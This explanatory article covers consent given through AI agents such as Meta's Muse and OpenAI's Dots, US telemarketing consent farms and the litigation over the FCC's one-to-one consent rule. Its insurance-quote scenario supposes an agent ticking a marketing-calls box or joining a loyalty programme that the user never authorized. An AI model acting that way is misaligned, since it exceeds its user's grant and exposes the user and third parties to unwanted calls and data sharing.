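# Consent given through AI agents: how it is obtained, recorded and withdrawn

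## What does it mean to consent through an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person through websites, accounts and other programs. In law, the person an agent acts for is called the principal; with consumer products, that is the user. When an agent books a hotel room, several people may have to agree to something. The user has to let the agent make the booking, the hotel requires every guest to accept its terms, and a travelling companion may want a say in who receives their passport number. Consent through an AI agent covers all of these agreements. They are hard to judge because the person whose permission counts is often absent when the agent ticks the box.

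Consent through an AI agent is partly an old problem, since people have long acted through brokers, lawyers and employees. On the web, people agree with a click that few of them think about. In US telemarketing, consent farms gathered these clicks in bulk, usually through misleading design, and sold them as permission to call. When people use an AI agent, they may not make the click themselves.

### From an instruction to a payment page

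ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it without step-by-step instructions.

Most errands need more access than that. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) use the example of an agent booking a holiday. Searching the web for ideas may need no special permission. Reading the user's calendar does, and most people have seen the screen where one application requests access to another's data. Buying the flight is harder to authorize safely. The user could paste a card number and a budget into the prompt, but the budget fails if the model doesn't follow it or someone tricks the model. South and colleagues prefer to authorize the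 agent on particular booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

They also separate authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorization, which determines what its holder may do. A password works well for authentication but poorly for authorization. An agent that logs in with the user's own password can reach whatever the user can reach in that account, whether or not the user had that access in mind. In one of their examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials and can open every patient record, just as the physician can.

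Consumer agents now have this kind of access on a large scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented the company's personal agent on September 8, 2026. Users message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and according to Meta it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by October 21, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. The number of accounts overstates use: internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Popular uses include connecting email and calendars, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, and Muse makes purchases through a connector from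 Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts.

OpenAI's rival product is Dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". Each Dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, and the user sets goals and defines what the Dot may do on its own (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). European data protection law, which defines consent strictly, therefore now bears directly on them.

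How often the user has to approve something depends on the stage of the task. At a login page, the agent requests a credential, and the user allows or denies it. 1Password, a password manager that advertises integrations with both Muse and Dots, does not show the agent the password. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a Dot stays signed in after that first approval until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. For some connected personal accounts, OpenAI also offers an "Always allow" setting, which permits supported future actions without repeated prompts, but not actions that need additional safety review.

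*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how users approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card's details. OpenAI expects that, over time, users will stop approving each purchase and instead set limits on spending, categories or time periods.

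These checks apply to payments. Many agreements on the web involve no payment at the moment of agreeing, such as terms of use, privacy notices and permission to share a phone number, so they never reach the Wallet screen. Whether the agent pauses for these depends on its settings and on any safety checks the company has built in.

### Three permissions that people confuse

A grant is the permission a user gives an agent, whether through a request such as "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for under $150 a night" or a setting such as "Always allow". Its scope is the actions, parties, data, amounts and period it covers. An agent usually involves more than one company, even though the user thinks of the grant as going to "the agent". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, points out that a single workflow may combine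 an AI model, third-party tools and downstream services maintained by different parties. A user who lets an agent read a calendar may therefore be giving several companies access to it.

Acceptance is the agreement that the agent gives to a third party in the user's name. When the agent ticks "I agree to the terms" on a hotel booking, the hotel has, or believes it has, a deal with the user. Acceptance depends on the user's grant but may go beyond it. For example, a user may ask for a hotel room without any thought of joining the hotel's loyalty programme, and the agent may join it anyway. The law of authority, which governs when one party can commit another, determines whether that acceptance still binds the user.

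An agent can also affect people who never instructed it. An agent that reads a user's inbox reads what friends and colleagues wrote, and one that arranges a dinner sends messages to the guests. The user cannot give permission on these people's behalf. Businesses may also object to dealing with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

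The three are easily confused because each party sees only the one closest to it. The company that runs the agent has a record of the grant, and the website has a log of the acceptance. Either can look like proof that "the user agreed". Technical work on delegation can only partly narrow the gap between them. South and colleagues want a website to be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. These checks all concern the grant, so a website could complete them without establishing whether the user knew anything about the terms, or whether the friend whose address the agent typed in would have minded.

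### What makes consent valid

Consent matters in ethics because it changes what other people may do. Without it, a surgeon's incision would be an assault. The best-known conditions for valid consent grew out of medical research. The Nuremberg Code, which US judges set down in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential and let subjects end an experiment they could no longer bear. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, listed information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, turned related ideas into a legal test for consent to the use of personal data. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative act.

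Consent is informed when the person knows what they are agreeing to. A shopper who signs up for a free trial without being told that it becomes a $40 monthly subscription has not given informed consent. The condition comes from ethics, which also sets a stricter standard than the law. The Belmont Report calls for comprehension, while legal tests tend to depend on what the company disclosed and how plainly.

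The requirement that consent be freely given is also an ethical idea before it is a legal one. If an employer asks staff to agree to location tracking on their own phones just before deciding on promotions, their agreement means little. Under the GDPR, anyone judging whether consent was freely given must consider whether a company made its service conditional on agreement to a use of data that the service does not need.

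Specific consent covers only what a person has agreed to. Someone who gives a shop a phone number so that the courier can call about a delivery has not consented to promotional texts. In ethics this follows from what consent is, since a patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to another. The GDPR sets a stricter requirement by tying consent to stated purposes.

The requirement that consent be given through a clear act is mainly a legal one. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person has to communicate, but companies and courts need a visible sign of it. A newsletter box that is already ticked at checkout is a common example of failing to get one. The preamble to the GDPR rules out such boxes, silence and inactivity as forms of consent.

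Consent is revocable when the person who gave it can take it back. An app that turns on location sharing with one tap but puts the off switch four menus deep doesn't meet this standard, nor would it meet the GDPR's requirement that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Research ethics has a similar rule for people in experiments. Contract law has no general equivalent. Someone who buys a sofa usually cannot cancel the sale after changing their mind, unless the shop or a statute gives a right of return.

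The same click can meet one legal standard for consent and fall short of another. US courts often hold people to online terms they had a fair chance to see, even if they didn't read them. US rules on automated marketing calls are stricter and require prior express written consent, which means a signed agreement from the person who will receive the calls. Under the GDPR, an insurer might not need consent to work out a quote, because the regulation separately permits data use that is necessary to act on a person's own request for a contract. A company that does rely on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. This requirement is part of the wider duty of accountability that Jenkins and colleagues take as a starting point for agents.

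All of these standards were developed for people who read, decide and act themselves. An agent may process all the terms while the user sees none of them, and it is not obvious whether the agent or the user has to be informed.

### Three car-insurance quotes

Suppose a user in the United States asks an agent to collect three car-insurance quotes and buy the cheapest if it costs under $1,400 a year. The user shares the car with a sister, and insurers commonly want to know about every regular driver. One of the three quote sites has a checkbox below the name and phone number fields, with prewritten text saying that the customer agrees to calls from "marketing partners". The page doesn't make clear whether the customer can get a quote without ticking the box.

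| Step | What the agent does | Permission at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Receives the errand and the $1,400 limit | The user's grant |
| Quote forms | Enters the user's details, then the sister's date of birth and driving record | The grant for the user's data; the sister's own permission for hers |
| Terms of use | Ticks "I agree" on each site | Acceptance in the user's name |
| Marketing box | Ticks it, leaves it empty or abandons the site | Acceptance, if the grant reaches that far |
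| Purchase | Pays for a policy and agrees to its conditions | The grant, for the price; acceptance, for the insurance contract |

The purchase seems to be the most important step, and the user gave the clearest instruction for it. However, that instruction sets the price but not the coverage, so a $1,310 policy with a far higher deductible (the part of a claim that the driver pays) would satisfy its wording.

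The user gave no instruction about phone calls. One could argue that anyone who asks for insurance quotes expects to leave a number and hear from salespeople, so ticking the box was part of the task. One could also argue that the user asked only for prices, and that the agent should not have decided whether unnamed companies could call. The usual conditions for consent do not resolve this by themselves. The agent, not the user, performed the clear act that consent requires. The user has not seen the information on the page, and the phrase "marketing partners" would not have told them who might call. They may be entitled to withdraw consent, but would first have to learn that the agent had given it.

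The sister may welcome cheaper insurance and may have told the user to go ahead, or she may not know that three websites now hold her driving record. The agent cannot tell which from the user's instruction.

If the agent uses a payment check like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, the user will see the policy, the price and the card before paying, but by then the agent has already submitted the form with the marketing checkbox.

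## How did telemarketing manufacture consent in bulk?

The "marketing partners" checkbox on the insurance form is a standard device of US telemarketing, and it is valuable because the law requires written consent for many sales calls. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, forbids robocalls (sales calls that play a recorded message) to anyone who has not agreed to them in writing. It also forbids sales calls to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, a free list for people who don't want such calls, unless the telemarketer has written permission or an existing business relationship with the person. A firm that wants to make a hundred million calls therefore needs a huge number of written agreements, and most people would presumably refuse if asked outright.

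Consent farms supply those agreements through websites that seem to be about something else, usually jobs or prizes. They then sell each person's contact details as a lead, with the supposed permission attached. In July 2023 the FTC and more than 100 federal and state partners announced over 180 actions against illegal telemarketing. Two of the FTC's five new cases were against the consent farms Fluent and Viceroy.

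Much of the detailed evidence about the trade comes from the complaints in these cases and a few later ones. The complaints contain the government's allegations, which no court tested at a trial because the companies settled. But they quote internal emails, contracts and sales figures at length, which makes them stronger evidence than a bare accusation.

### One lead, from text message to robocall

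Fluent, a New York company, ran thousands of websites through its subsidiaries. The *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf, describes enough of the pages to trace a typical visitor's path from start to finish.

The visitor might get a text that reads, "Your $1000 Walmart Giftcard is reserved for 4:51 minutes." The text would not come from Fluent, which paid outside marketers, which it called publishers, to bring people to its sites. Fluent let these publishers use publishers of their own, about whom it generally knew nothing.

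The link leads to a reward site with a large picture of a gift card and a question such as "Do you like to shop online?" Both "YES" and "NO" open the next page. The programme requirements and the privacy policy are at the bottom, so visitors on phones, which accounted for 80 to 85 percent of Fluent's traffic, have to scroll to find them. The visitor then "confirms" an email address and fills in "the basics", which include a home address, date of birth and mobile number. According to small grey text on the page, pressing "Continue" means agreeing to a privacy policy that purports to let Fluent sell this information.

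A survey follows, sometimes with dozens of questions about health, money and work. One question was whether the visitor or a relative had a history of cancer. According to fine print above the answer buttons, any answer gave a named law firm and unnamed "third parties" permission to autodial the visitor about the drug Zantac.

Fluent relied most on the page that came after the survey. From about 2019 to 2021, this page asked visitors to "confirm" their information to finish registering, and showed the name and phone number they had typed earlier. At the bottom were two large green buttons, "Continue" and "I CONFIRM", the second with a checkbox. According to a block of small grey text on a white background, ticking the box meant agreeing to sales calls and texts, some of them recorded, from "marketing partners". The wording beside the box combined this agreement with confirmation that the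 phone number was correct, so visitors gave both with a single tick.

The companies' names were behind a link, in an alphabetical list that was sometimes hundreds of entries long, with a note that a "select group" of them might call. Some entries were only initials, such as "CAC" and "RMC". One client sold cruises and hearing aids under the name "Support First" and walk-in tubs under the name "Career Advisor". Clients could also transfer a call to other advertisers who were not on the list. Even a visitor who read every entry would not have known who would call or what the call would be about.

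To get a $1,000 gift card, people still had to complete 25 "deals", many of them trial subscriptions that turned into monthly charges. Between February 2017 and March 2020, 187 million people registered on Fluent's reward sites, and 7,527 of them, about one in 25,000, received the reward they had come for.

Job seekers went through a similar sequence. An email with the subject "RE: Your upcoming Interview" led to a page with the UPS logo, fields for a birth date and phone number, and the message "Almost done!" Fluent received hundreds of complaints and inquiries about such emails. One person who believed Amazon had arranged an interview wrote, "could you please let me know when and do I have my interview".

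Fluent sold the details to companies that called about pain cream, solar energy, extended car warranties, debt reduction and many other things. One set of calls is more than an allegation, because a federal court found, in a private lawsuit against the debt-reduction company Freedom Financial, that callers had used information from Fluent to place nearly one million robocalls in about seven months.

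### What each sale hides

Consent laundering means passing a weak or misdirected consent through intermediaries until it looks like valid permission for someone else. The government accused Fluent of giving its clients false assurances, but laundering can also work without lies if each sale leaves something out.

Viceroy's two owners, for example, had no other employees and ran the job sites quick-jobs.com and localjobsindex.com. They sold at least 46,562,557 leads to 37 clients between August 2018 and September 2021 for $3,875,758, or about 8 cents each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Relief* (2023).

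Viceroy's database stored the date and time of each click and gave every visitor a unique identifier. A buyer received the person's name, phone number, email, IP address, location, high school graduation year and date of visit. No one could tell from these fields that the registration form had looked compulsory. It had red asterisks and showed an error message to anyone who left it blank, while the "Skip Here" link was at the end of a block of small print. The fields also didn't show that the list of up to 90 partners appeared only when a visitor held the mouse over one word. Under the privacy policy, which was on another page, people who registered supposedly waived their rights under the telemarketing rules.

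Buyers got a contractual promise instead of the page itself. A company called Target Marketing had Viceroy agree that each record would include evidence of prior express written consent and that Viceroy alone was responsible for obeying the law. Such clauses let a buyer say it had insisted on consent and gave it little reason to check the website.

| Sale | What the buyer gets | What drops out of sight |
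|---|---|---|
| Website to broker | Contact details with a date, time and IP address | The advertisement, the page design and the way to skip the form |
| Broker to call centre | A file of phone numbers and a contractual promise of consent | The website, and the partner list as it stood that day |
| Call centre to seller | A live call with someone who may be interested | That the person had been looking for a job |

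One of Viceroy's call-centre clients, Yodel Technologies, was not on the partner list, but the government believed it made over 14 million calls relying on consent from Viceroy's sites. Yodel was calling for other companies, so the person who answered might hear from a business two or three sales away from the job site.

One lead shows how little the companies later in the chain knew. On May 17, 2018, someone visited quick-jobs.com. That person later got a sales call from Citizens Disability, a company that represents people in claims for disability benefits, and complained. In July one of Viceroy's clients, Lead Pulse Media, wrote to Viceroy about the complaint and asked for the "specific url" that had produced the lead. Lead Pulse Media was already dealing with the complaint but didn't know on which page the person had supposedly agreed. One of Viceroy's owners then signed an affidavit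 stating that the person had visited the site and entered a name, age, email address and phone number. That may well have been true, but it did not establish that someone searching for a job wanted calls about disability benefits.

Some buyers knew what Viceroy's page looked like because they helped write it. Education Dynamics, another client, asked Viceroy to add the words "or other opportunities" and "prerecorded messages" to its disclosure, and Viceroy changed the page within days. A third client had Viceroy add an energy company to the partner list. Other buyers may have preferred not to know, and it is hard to tell from a row of data which kind of buyer was involved.

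### Compliance and volume at Fluent

Fluent claimed to receive more than 900,000 registrations a day. In 2018 and 2019 it sold over 620 million leads for $93.4 million, or about 15 cents each. The number of leads is nearly twice the US population, so Fluent must have sold many people's details more than once. At that price, a company can't spend much on checking whether a person meant to agree.

Fluent's written rules for publishers were strict. They banned words such as "won" and "congratulations" in advertisements, and until early 2021 company policy called for dropping any publisher that broke the rules seriously or repeatedly. Fluent also subscribed to a monitoring service, which flagged thousands of deceptive emails between July 2019 and February 2021. But sales executives, who were responsible for revenue, decided whether to discipline publishers. The U.S. Department of Justice gave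 several examples of what followed.

In July 2018 the compliance manager warned that a publisher called Sphere Digital was one violation away from removal. That November, Sphere offered to drop an affiliate over a deceptive Walmart email, but the Fluent manager who handled Sphere declined, writing that it was "not a big deal". She had earlier advised Sphere on subject lines: "I find anything with congratulations works well."

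Another publisher, Nexys Media, ran an advertisement that Fluent's compliance director called "100% false & deceptive". About a month later, a manager on the sales side forwarded a similar Nexys email to a colleague and told the colleague to have it stopped, "unless you're telling me it's big volume". Nexys campaigns brought in 14.8 million registrations in under three years.

The largest example involved advertisements for job interviews that didn't exist. A senior Fluent executive asked All Inbox, one of the biggest publishers, what would happen if it had to stop promising interviews. All Inbox replied that the effect would be huge, since over 90 percent of its advertisements made that claim. All Inbox changed nothing, and the executive suggested that it promote Amazon jobs next. From February 2017 to December 2019, All Inbox's traffic produced 31.6 million registrations and $12.7 million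 for Fluent. That is about 40 cents per registration, compared with 15 cents per lead. The difference would fit a business that sold each registration two or three times, though Fluent may also have had other income from these visitors.

Fluent treated refusals similarly. US law gives senders of commercial email ten days to stop after a person opts out. Fluent collected opt-out requests in a suppression list, and its contracts required publishers to keep their copies up to date. It received an automatic alert whenever a publisher had not downloaded the list for ten days, or when someone complained of getting an email more than ten days after unsubscribing. Between February 2017 and March 2020 it received hundreds of these alerts, many covering several complaints. According to the government, Fluent kept authorizing and paying the publishers concerned.

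Fluent's general counsel described the company's idea of consent when he testified in a private class action under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the 1991 statute behind the requirement of prior express written consent for automated marketing calls. A lawyer asked whether Fluent had ever tested if people knew what they were agreeing to. He cited no test and asked "what element of the TCPA requires that consumers be aware that they've given consent". He added that if people were not aware of what they were doing, they should be.

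This reading of the rules has some basis. They require a signed agreement and a clear and conspicuous disclosure, and don't require proof of what the signer was thinking. But the disclosure has to be conspicuous so that people will notice it, and a company defeats that purpose when it designs the page so that they won't and then relies on the signature.

Several clients told Fluent that its consent screens were legally deficient, and Fluent generally refused to change them. It settled with the government for a civil penalty of $2.5 million. That was 2.7 percent of its lead revenue for 2018 and 2019, or less than half a cent per lead, and the business had been running since at least 2011. The other terms may have hurt Fluent more. According to the FTC, the order banned Fluent from any part in robocalls, limited lead generation on its job sites to email marketing and required it to delete all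 the consumer information it had collected.

Viceroy's $913,636 penalty was almost a quarter of its lead revenue, but the order suspended part of the penalty because the defendants could not pay.

### Consent from somewhere else

In the Fluent and Viceroy cases, someone had at least clicked on the page in question, but Response Tree, a California lead generator, allegedly sold leads for which no one had.

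The FTC announced the case in January 2024. Response Tree ran more than 50 websites, including PatriotRefi.com, which invited homeowners to request a quote for refinancing a mortgage. Many of the homeowners, possibly all, never got a quote. At its peak the company had an average of 10,000 fresh leads for sale a day, and as many as 50,000 on some days.

Rothermel and Prapaisilp, summarizing the complaint in *FTC Bans Lead Generator from Participating in Robocalls in $7 Million Settlement*, noted that Response Tree's disclosure didn't match its own page. The small print described what people agreed to by clicking "Submit", but the button read "GET YOUR FAST FREE QUOTE". More seriously, the government alleged that Response Tree obtained some leads from other sources and falsified their metadata to make them look as if they came from its own sites. A buyer who checked such a lead would have found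 a plausible website, but the person whose number it was might never have opened it.

In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*, Response Tree and its president neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order barred them from collecting or selling consumers' details as leads and imposed a $7 million penalty, suspended because they could not pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Suit Against Lead Generator*.

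A person's consent can also be genuine but apply to something unrelated to the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, dealt with such a case in December 2022 in *In the Matter of Urth Access, LLC* (2022). It involved a group of callers that seemed to be behind about 40 percent of student-loan robocalls that October. A recorded voice promised to cancel $10,000 of debt and told listeners to press 5. The industry body that tracks down illegal calls traced these to Urth Access, a phone company with close ties to the callers. Urth Access responded with "consent logs", records of names, phone numbers and addresses that people had allegedly entered in online forms.

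None of the websites in the logs had any apparent connection with student loans. The FCC's enforcement bureau reasoned that people had, at best, agreed to calls about health insurance. The forms on these sites referred to "marketing partners" and linked to a second website that named 5,329 of them. At one second per name, the list would take almost an hour and a half to read. The bureau concluded that such a list could not demonstrate consent to calls from any one of the companies on it.

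Urth Access had ignored a subpoena and a cease-and-desist letter, so the bureau made its findings without hearing the company's defence and described the violations as apparent. The bureau then directed every US phone company to investigate the calls and take steps to stop carrying them.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Later cases involved larger sums and also reached a company that bought leads. On August 7, 2025, the FTC announced a $45 million settlement with MediaAlpha, which ran websites for people looking for health insurance. The agency alleged that MediaAlpha auctioned visitors' information to telemarketers and other lead generators, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Takes Aim at Online Lead Generator*. A settlement with Assurance IQ, which the FTC also accused of misleading consumers about healthcare services, brought the total to $145 million, according to FOX 26 Houston's *FTC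 nets $145 million settlement over robocall scheme targeting consumers* (2025).

In September 2025 the government sued Citizens Disability, the company behind the call that the quick-jobs.com visitor had complained about seven years earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that about 90 percent of the company's leads from January 2019 to May 2023 came from lead generators, and that Fluent and Digital Media Solutions supplied the vast majority of the leads it bought. Digital Media Solutions had bought leads from Viceroy. Citizens Disability and its contractors allegedly made more than 25.7 million calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry between 2019 and 2022.

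The government rejected the consents collected on two of the websites. A coupon site told visitors in small print that they agreed to calls, but it did not name Citizens Disability or any other caller. A sweepstakes site did name the company, but only in a list of about 290 partners behind a link in blue text on a blue background. Visitors supposedly gave all of them permission by clicking a button that read "CONFIRM YOUR ENTRY".

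The Justice Department also considered Citizens Disability to share the blame for its contractors' calls. The company's contracts authorized lead generators and call centres to phone people on its behalf, and they typically used one of its business names, so the department treated them as its agents in the ordinary legal sense. The company settled and must now supervise its vendors strictly, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Settle with Disability Advocacy Company*.

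The FTC's action of October 2026 was milder and only partly on the same subject. As the season for choosing health plans began, its staff sent warning letters to 25 companies that market such plans or generate leads for them. Newsroom America's *FTC Warns 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers and Lead Generators Over Deceptive Advertising* (2026) reported that the letters warned against deceiving people about the plans' terms and that the agency did not name the companies. The letters did not allege that any recipient had broken the law, though the FTC said it would send more, according to EconoTimes' *FTC Says It Is Sending Warning Letters to 25 Health Plan Marketers* (2026). They are evidence that the agency still watches lead generators, but not a new ruling on consent.

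### Six separate faults

The cases contain at least six faults, not all of them due to deceptive web pages, and fixing one would leave most of the others in place.

The most visible method was to deceive people about what they were agreeing to when they clicked. They believed they were confirming an address or entering a prize draw. A plain question in normal-sized type, with an equally plain way to decline, would have prevented this.

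Even a completely honest page could bundle consent to calls from 290 companies into one tick box, and hardly anyone could form a view on each company. The telemarketing rules already require consent to calls from a specific seller, so the government argued that these lists were invalid whatever the font size.

Resale is a problem even when a person has knowingly agreed to calls from one company. Once that company sells the number, a caller such as Yodel can phone the person on the basis of an agreement in which Yodel was not named.

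If the seller of a lead invents the website it came from, a better consent form won't help, because the person never saw the form. Buyers need a way to check the consent record without relying on the seller's word, and several services now offer to certify leads for this purpose.

Ignoring refusals would be wrong even if every original consent had been perfect. Fluent's publishers had access to an up-to-date list of people who had opted out, and any telemarketer can pay for access to the Do Not Call Registry. Not checking these lists saved effort and left more people to contact.

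Unlike the other faults, payment by volume doesn't invalidate any particular consent, but it helps explain why they lasted so long. Fluent earned money for each lead and its publishers earned money for the traffic they sent, so a clearer page or an honest advertisement would have immediately cost both of them income. Fluent's compliance staff saw the problem and warned about it, but the people who could act on their warnings had revenue targets to meet.

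## Can the law require consent to one party at a time?

In 2023 the FCC tried to stop consent farms from selling one ticked box to hundreds of callers, by adopting a rule that would have made each written consent valid for only one company. A federal appeals court struck down the rule before it took effect, reasoning that a person can clearly agree to hear from several companies at once. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which is still in force, requires the written agreement for a robocall to name a specific seller.

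### From written consent to one seller at a time

The TCPA prohibits calls that use an automatic dialer or an artificial or recorded voice unless the caller has the "prior express consent of the called party". The FCC applies this to text messages too. Congress did not define consent and left the agency to issue regulations to "implement" the statute.

In 2012 the FCC decided that consent to automated marketing calls had to be in writing. Under its definition of prior express written consent, the signed agreement must clearly authorize "the seller" to send automated marketing to a particular phone number. An electronic signature is enough, so ticking a box can count. The agreement must also disclose, clearly and conspicuously, that signing it permits such calls and that nobody has to sign to buy something. The insurance form with the "marketing partners" checkbox seems not to meet the disclosure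 requirement, since it doesn't state that customers can leave the box empty.

The FCC's *Opposition to Motion for Stay Pending Review*, a later court filing, gives two reasons for requiring written consent. People can misunderstand a question that a telemarketer asks aloud, and signing is a more conspicuous act than saying yes. For calls that most people want, such as those about school closings or credit card fraud, the agency accepted consent in any form.

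Websites then made written consent very easy to collect. The same filing mentions an insurance company's site that linked to a list of 8,423 entities. Attorneys general from 28 states told the FCC that requesting one insurance quote could set off thousands of robocalls and texts.

The FCC responded in December 2023 with two new limits, published in *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2024). The one-seller rule allowed each consent to authorize only one identified company. The related-topic rule required calls to be "logically and topically" related to the website where the person agreed. For example, consent given on a site for comparing car loans would not cover calls about loan consolidation. The FCC declined to define the phrase further.

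The FCC also restated principles it considered part of existing law. The caller must prove that it had consent and may not rely on a lead generator to keep the proof. Consent given to one seller can't be sold to another.

### The arguments before the rule

The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a group of more than 20 businesses including lead generators and companies that buy their leads, challenged the rule in court. It defended comparison-shopping websites, where a visitor describes the insurance or loan they want and the site matches them with companies that offer it. These companies pay for the visitor's details and then call with quotes. For a visitor who understands the arrangement, the purpose of the site is to get calls from several companies. At the FCC, Gomez (2023) acknowledged in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* that such sites make choosing less overwhelming.

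The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy added that the rule could significantly raise costs for small firms that trade in leads. The FCC replied that nobody had offered supporting data, and estimated the harm from unwanted and illegal calls at $13.5 billion or more a year. It also said websites could still list sellers with a box beside each, or link to a seller's own page. Companies without consent to robocalls could send an email or have an employee dial the number. A shopper who wanted five quotes by robocall would have had to tick five boxes, which is a small burden if the list is short.

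Consumer groups wanted the loophole closed but opposed the FCC's first draft, which would have recognized consent to several companies at once if their names were on the same page and their business was related to the site's. Saunders, Frascella and Carter (2023) argued in *Comments of National Consumer Law Center* that this would weaken the law, because the 2012 definition already limited consent to one company. The definition refers twice to "the seller", in the singular. A companion rule on calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry requires a written agreement to hear from "this seller".

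Supporters of requiring separate consent for each company also argued that it makes consent easier to withdraw. When one agreement covers a list of companies, a person who tells one caller to stop has not stopped the others, and may not know who they are. If each agreement covers one company, the person can end it in a single conversation.

Saunders and colleagues' argument about signatures applies to the linked lists that consent farms used. Under the federal E-Sign Act, an electronic signature has to be attached to or logically associated with a document, and the person has to intend to sign that document. They doubted that anyone who ticks a box intends to sign agreements with companies whose names appear only behind a link. They did not object to a page with many boxes, each for a different seller.

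In its final rule, the FCC adopted the one-seller limit these groups wanted, but it amended the definition to do so. They had asked the agency to reaffirm and enforce the existing text.

### Bank A and Bank B

On January 24, 2025, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia struck down the FCC's one-to-one consent rule, one business day before it was due to take effect. The FCC had announced a one-year postponement that day, according to Pierce Atwood's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC's TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* (2025).

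In *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit started from the FCC's power to "implement" the statute. The court took this to mean that the FCC could carry out the statute but not change it. The FCC could therefore define consent reasonably but could not demand more than Congress had. Because Congress left "consent" undefined, the court gave it the meaning it has in common law, the body of law judges have built up through past decisions.

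Under common law, consent is a willingness for something to happen, and a person must give it voluntarily. It is express if the person states it "clearly and unmistakably", and prior if they do so before the call. Whether someone has consented depends heavily on the facts. These definitions do not limit how many companies a person may agree to hear from, or on what subjects.

The judges tested both of the FCC's limits on simple forms, most of which came from the coalition's brief.

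| What the person ticks | Under the FCC's 2023 rule | Under the court's reading of the statute |
|---|---|---|
| One box for calls from Bank A and Bank B | No consent | Can be consent to both |
| Two boxes, one for each bank | Presumably consent to both | Can be consent to both |
| On a car-loan site, one box for Bank A's calls about car loans and another for its calls about loan consolidation | Consent to the car-loan calls only | Can be consent to both kinds of call |
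| Three boxes for mortgage companies and a fourth for a home repair business | No consent to the home repair calls | Can be consent to all four |

When the last example came up at oral argument, the FCC's lawyer agreed that the new rule would cancel the fourth tick, and that the statute alone would "absolutely" allow it. The agency had also conceded in writing that a person might, in some situations, willingly agree to robocalls from "multiple named intermediaries". These admissions badly damaged its case, because such consent could not exist under the rule.

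Earlier cases also suggested that one consent can cover several parties. In *Gorss Motels*, hotels had signed franchise agreements accepting faxes from a hotel company and its "affiliates". The court treated this as express permission even though the agreements didn't list the affiliates. In *Mais*, a man's wife had consented to robocalls from more than one entity.

The FCC had argued in its earlier filing that such cases depended on context. A hotel owner who signs a franchise agreement knows who the other party is and expects to hear from its suppliers, whereas someone who clicks a link on a comparison site does not expect hundreds of callers. This difference is a good reason to doubt many online consents, but the FCC used it to defend a rule that applied in every context, even when the person knew exactly what they were doing.

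The agency also argued that people should not be "presumed" to agree willingly to calls from a long list of companies. The Eleventh Circuit answered that a presumption about people in general does not determine whether a particular person consented. It described the Urth Access case, which involved a list of more than 5,000 partners, as an enforcement action with "particularly egregious facts" that could not expand the FCC's powers. The court did not decide whether agreeing to such a list could ever count as consent.

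### The old definition returns, with less force

In April 2025, the FCC said it would not challenge the decision, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC's Final Rule on Consent Kills One-to-One Consent Requirement* (2025). The court's order took formal effect on April 30. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), published and effective on August 29, restored the 2012 definition to the regulations in place of the 2023 limits, which had never applied to any call.

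This also restored the two references to "the seller" on which the National Consumer Law Center relied. The Center's argument is still available in principle, because the judges said the 2012 definition was not before them. But a court that accepts their account of consent would probably reject a one-seller limit in the old definition for the same reason they rejected it in the new one.

The requirement of written consent has since become easier to challenge as well. Many lower courts used to treat the FCC's interpretations as binding, because under a federal statute direct challenges to the agency's orders go to the courts of appeals. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that judges hearing TCPA lawsuits must interpret the Act themselves and need not adopt the FCC's reading.

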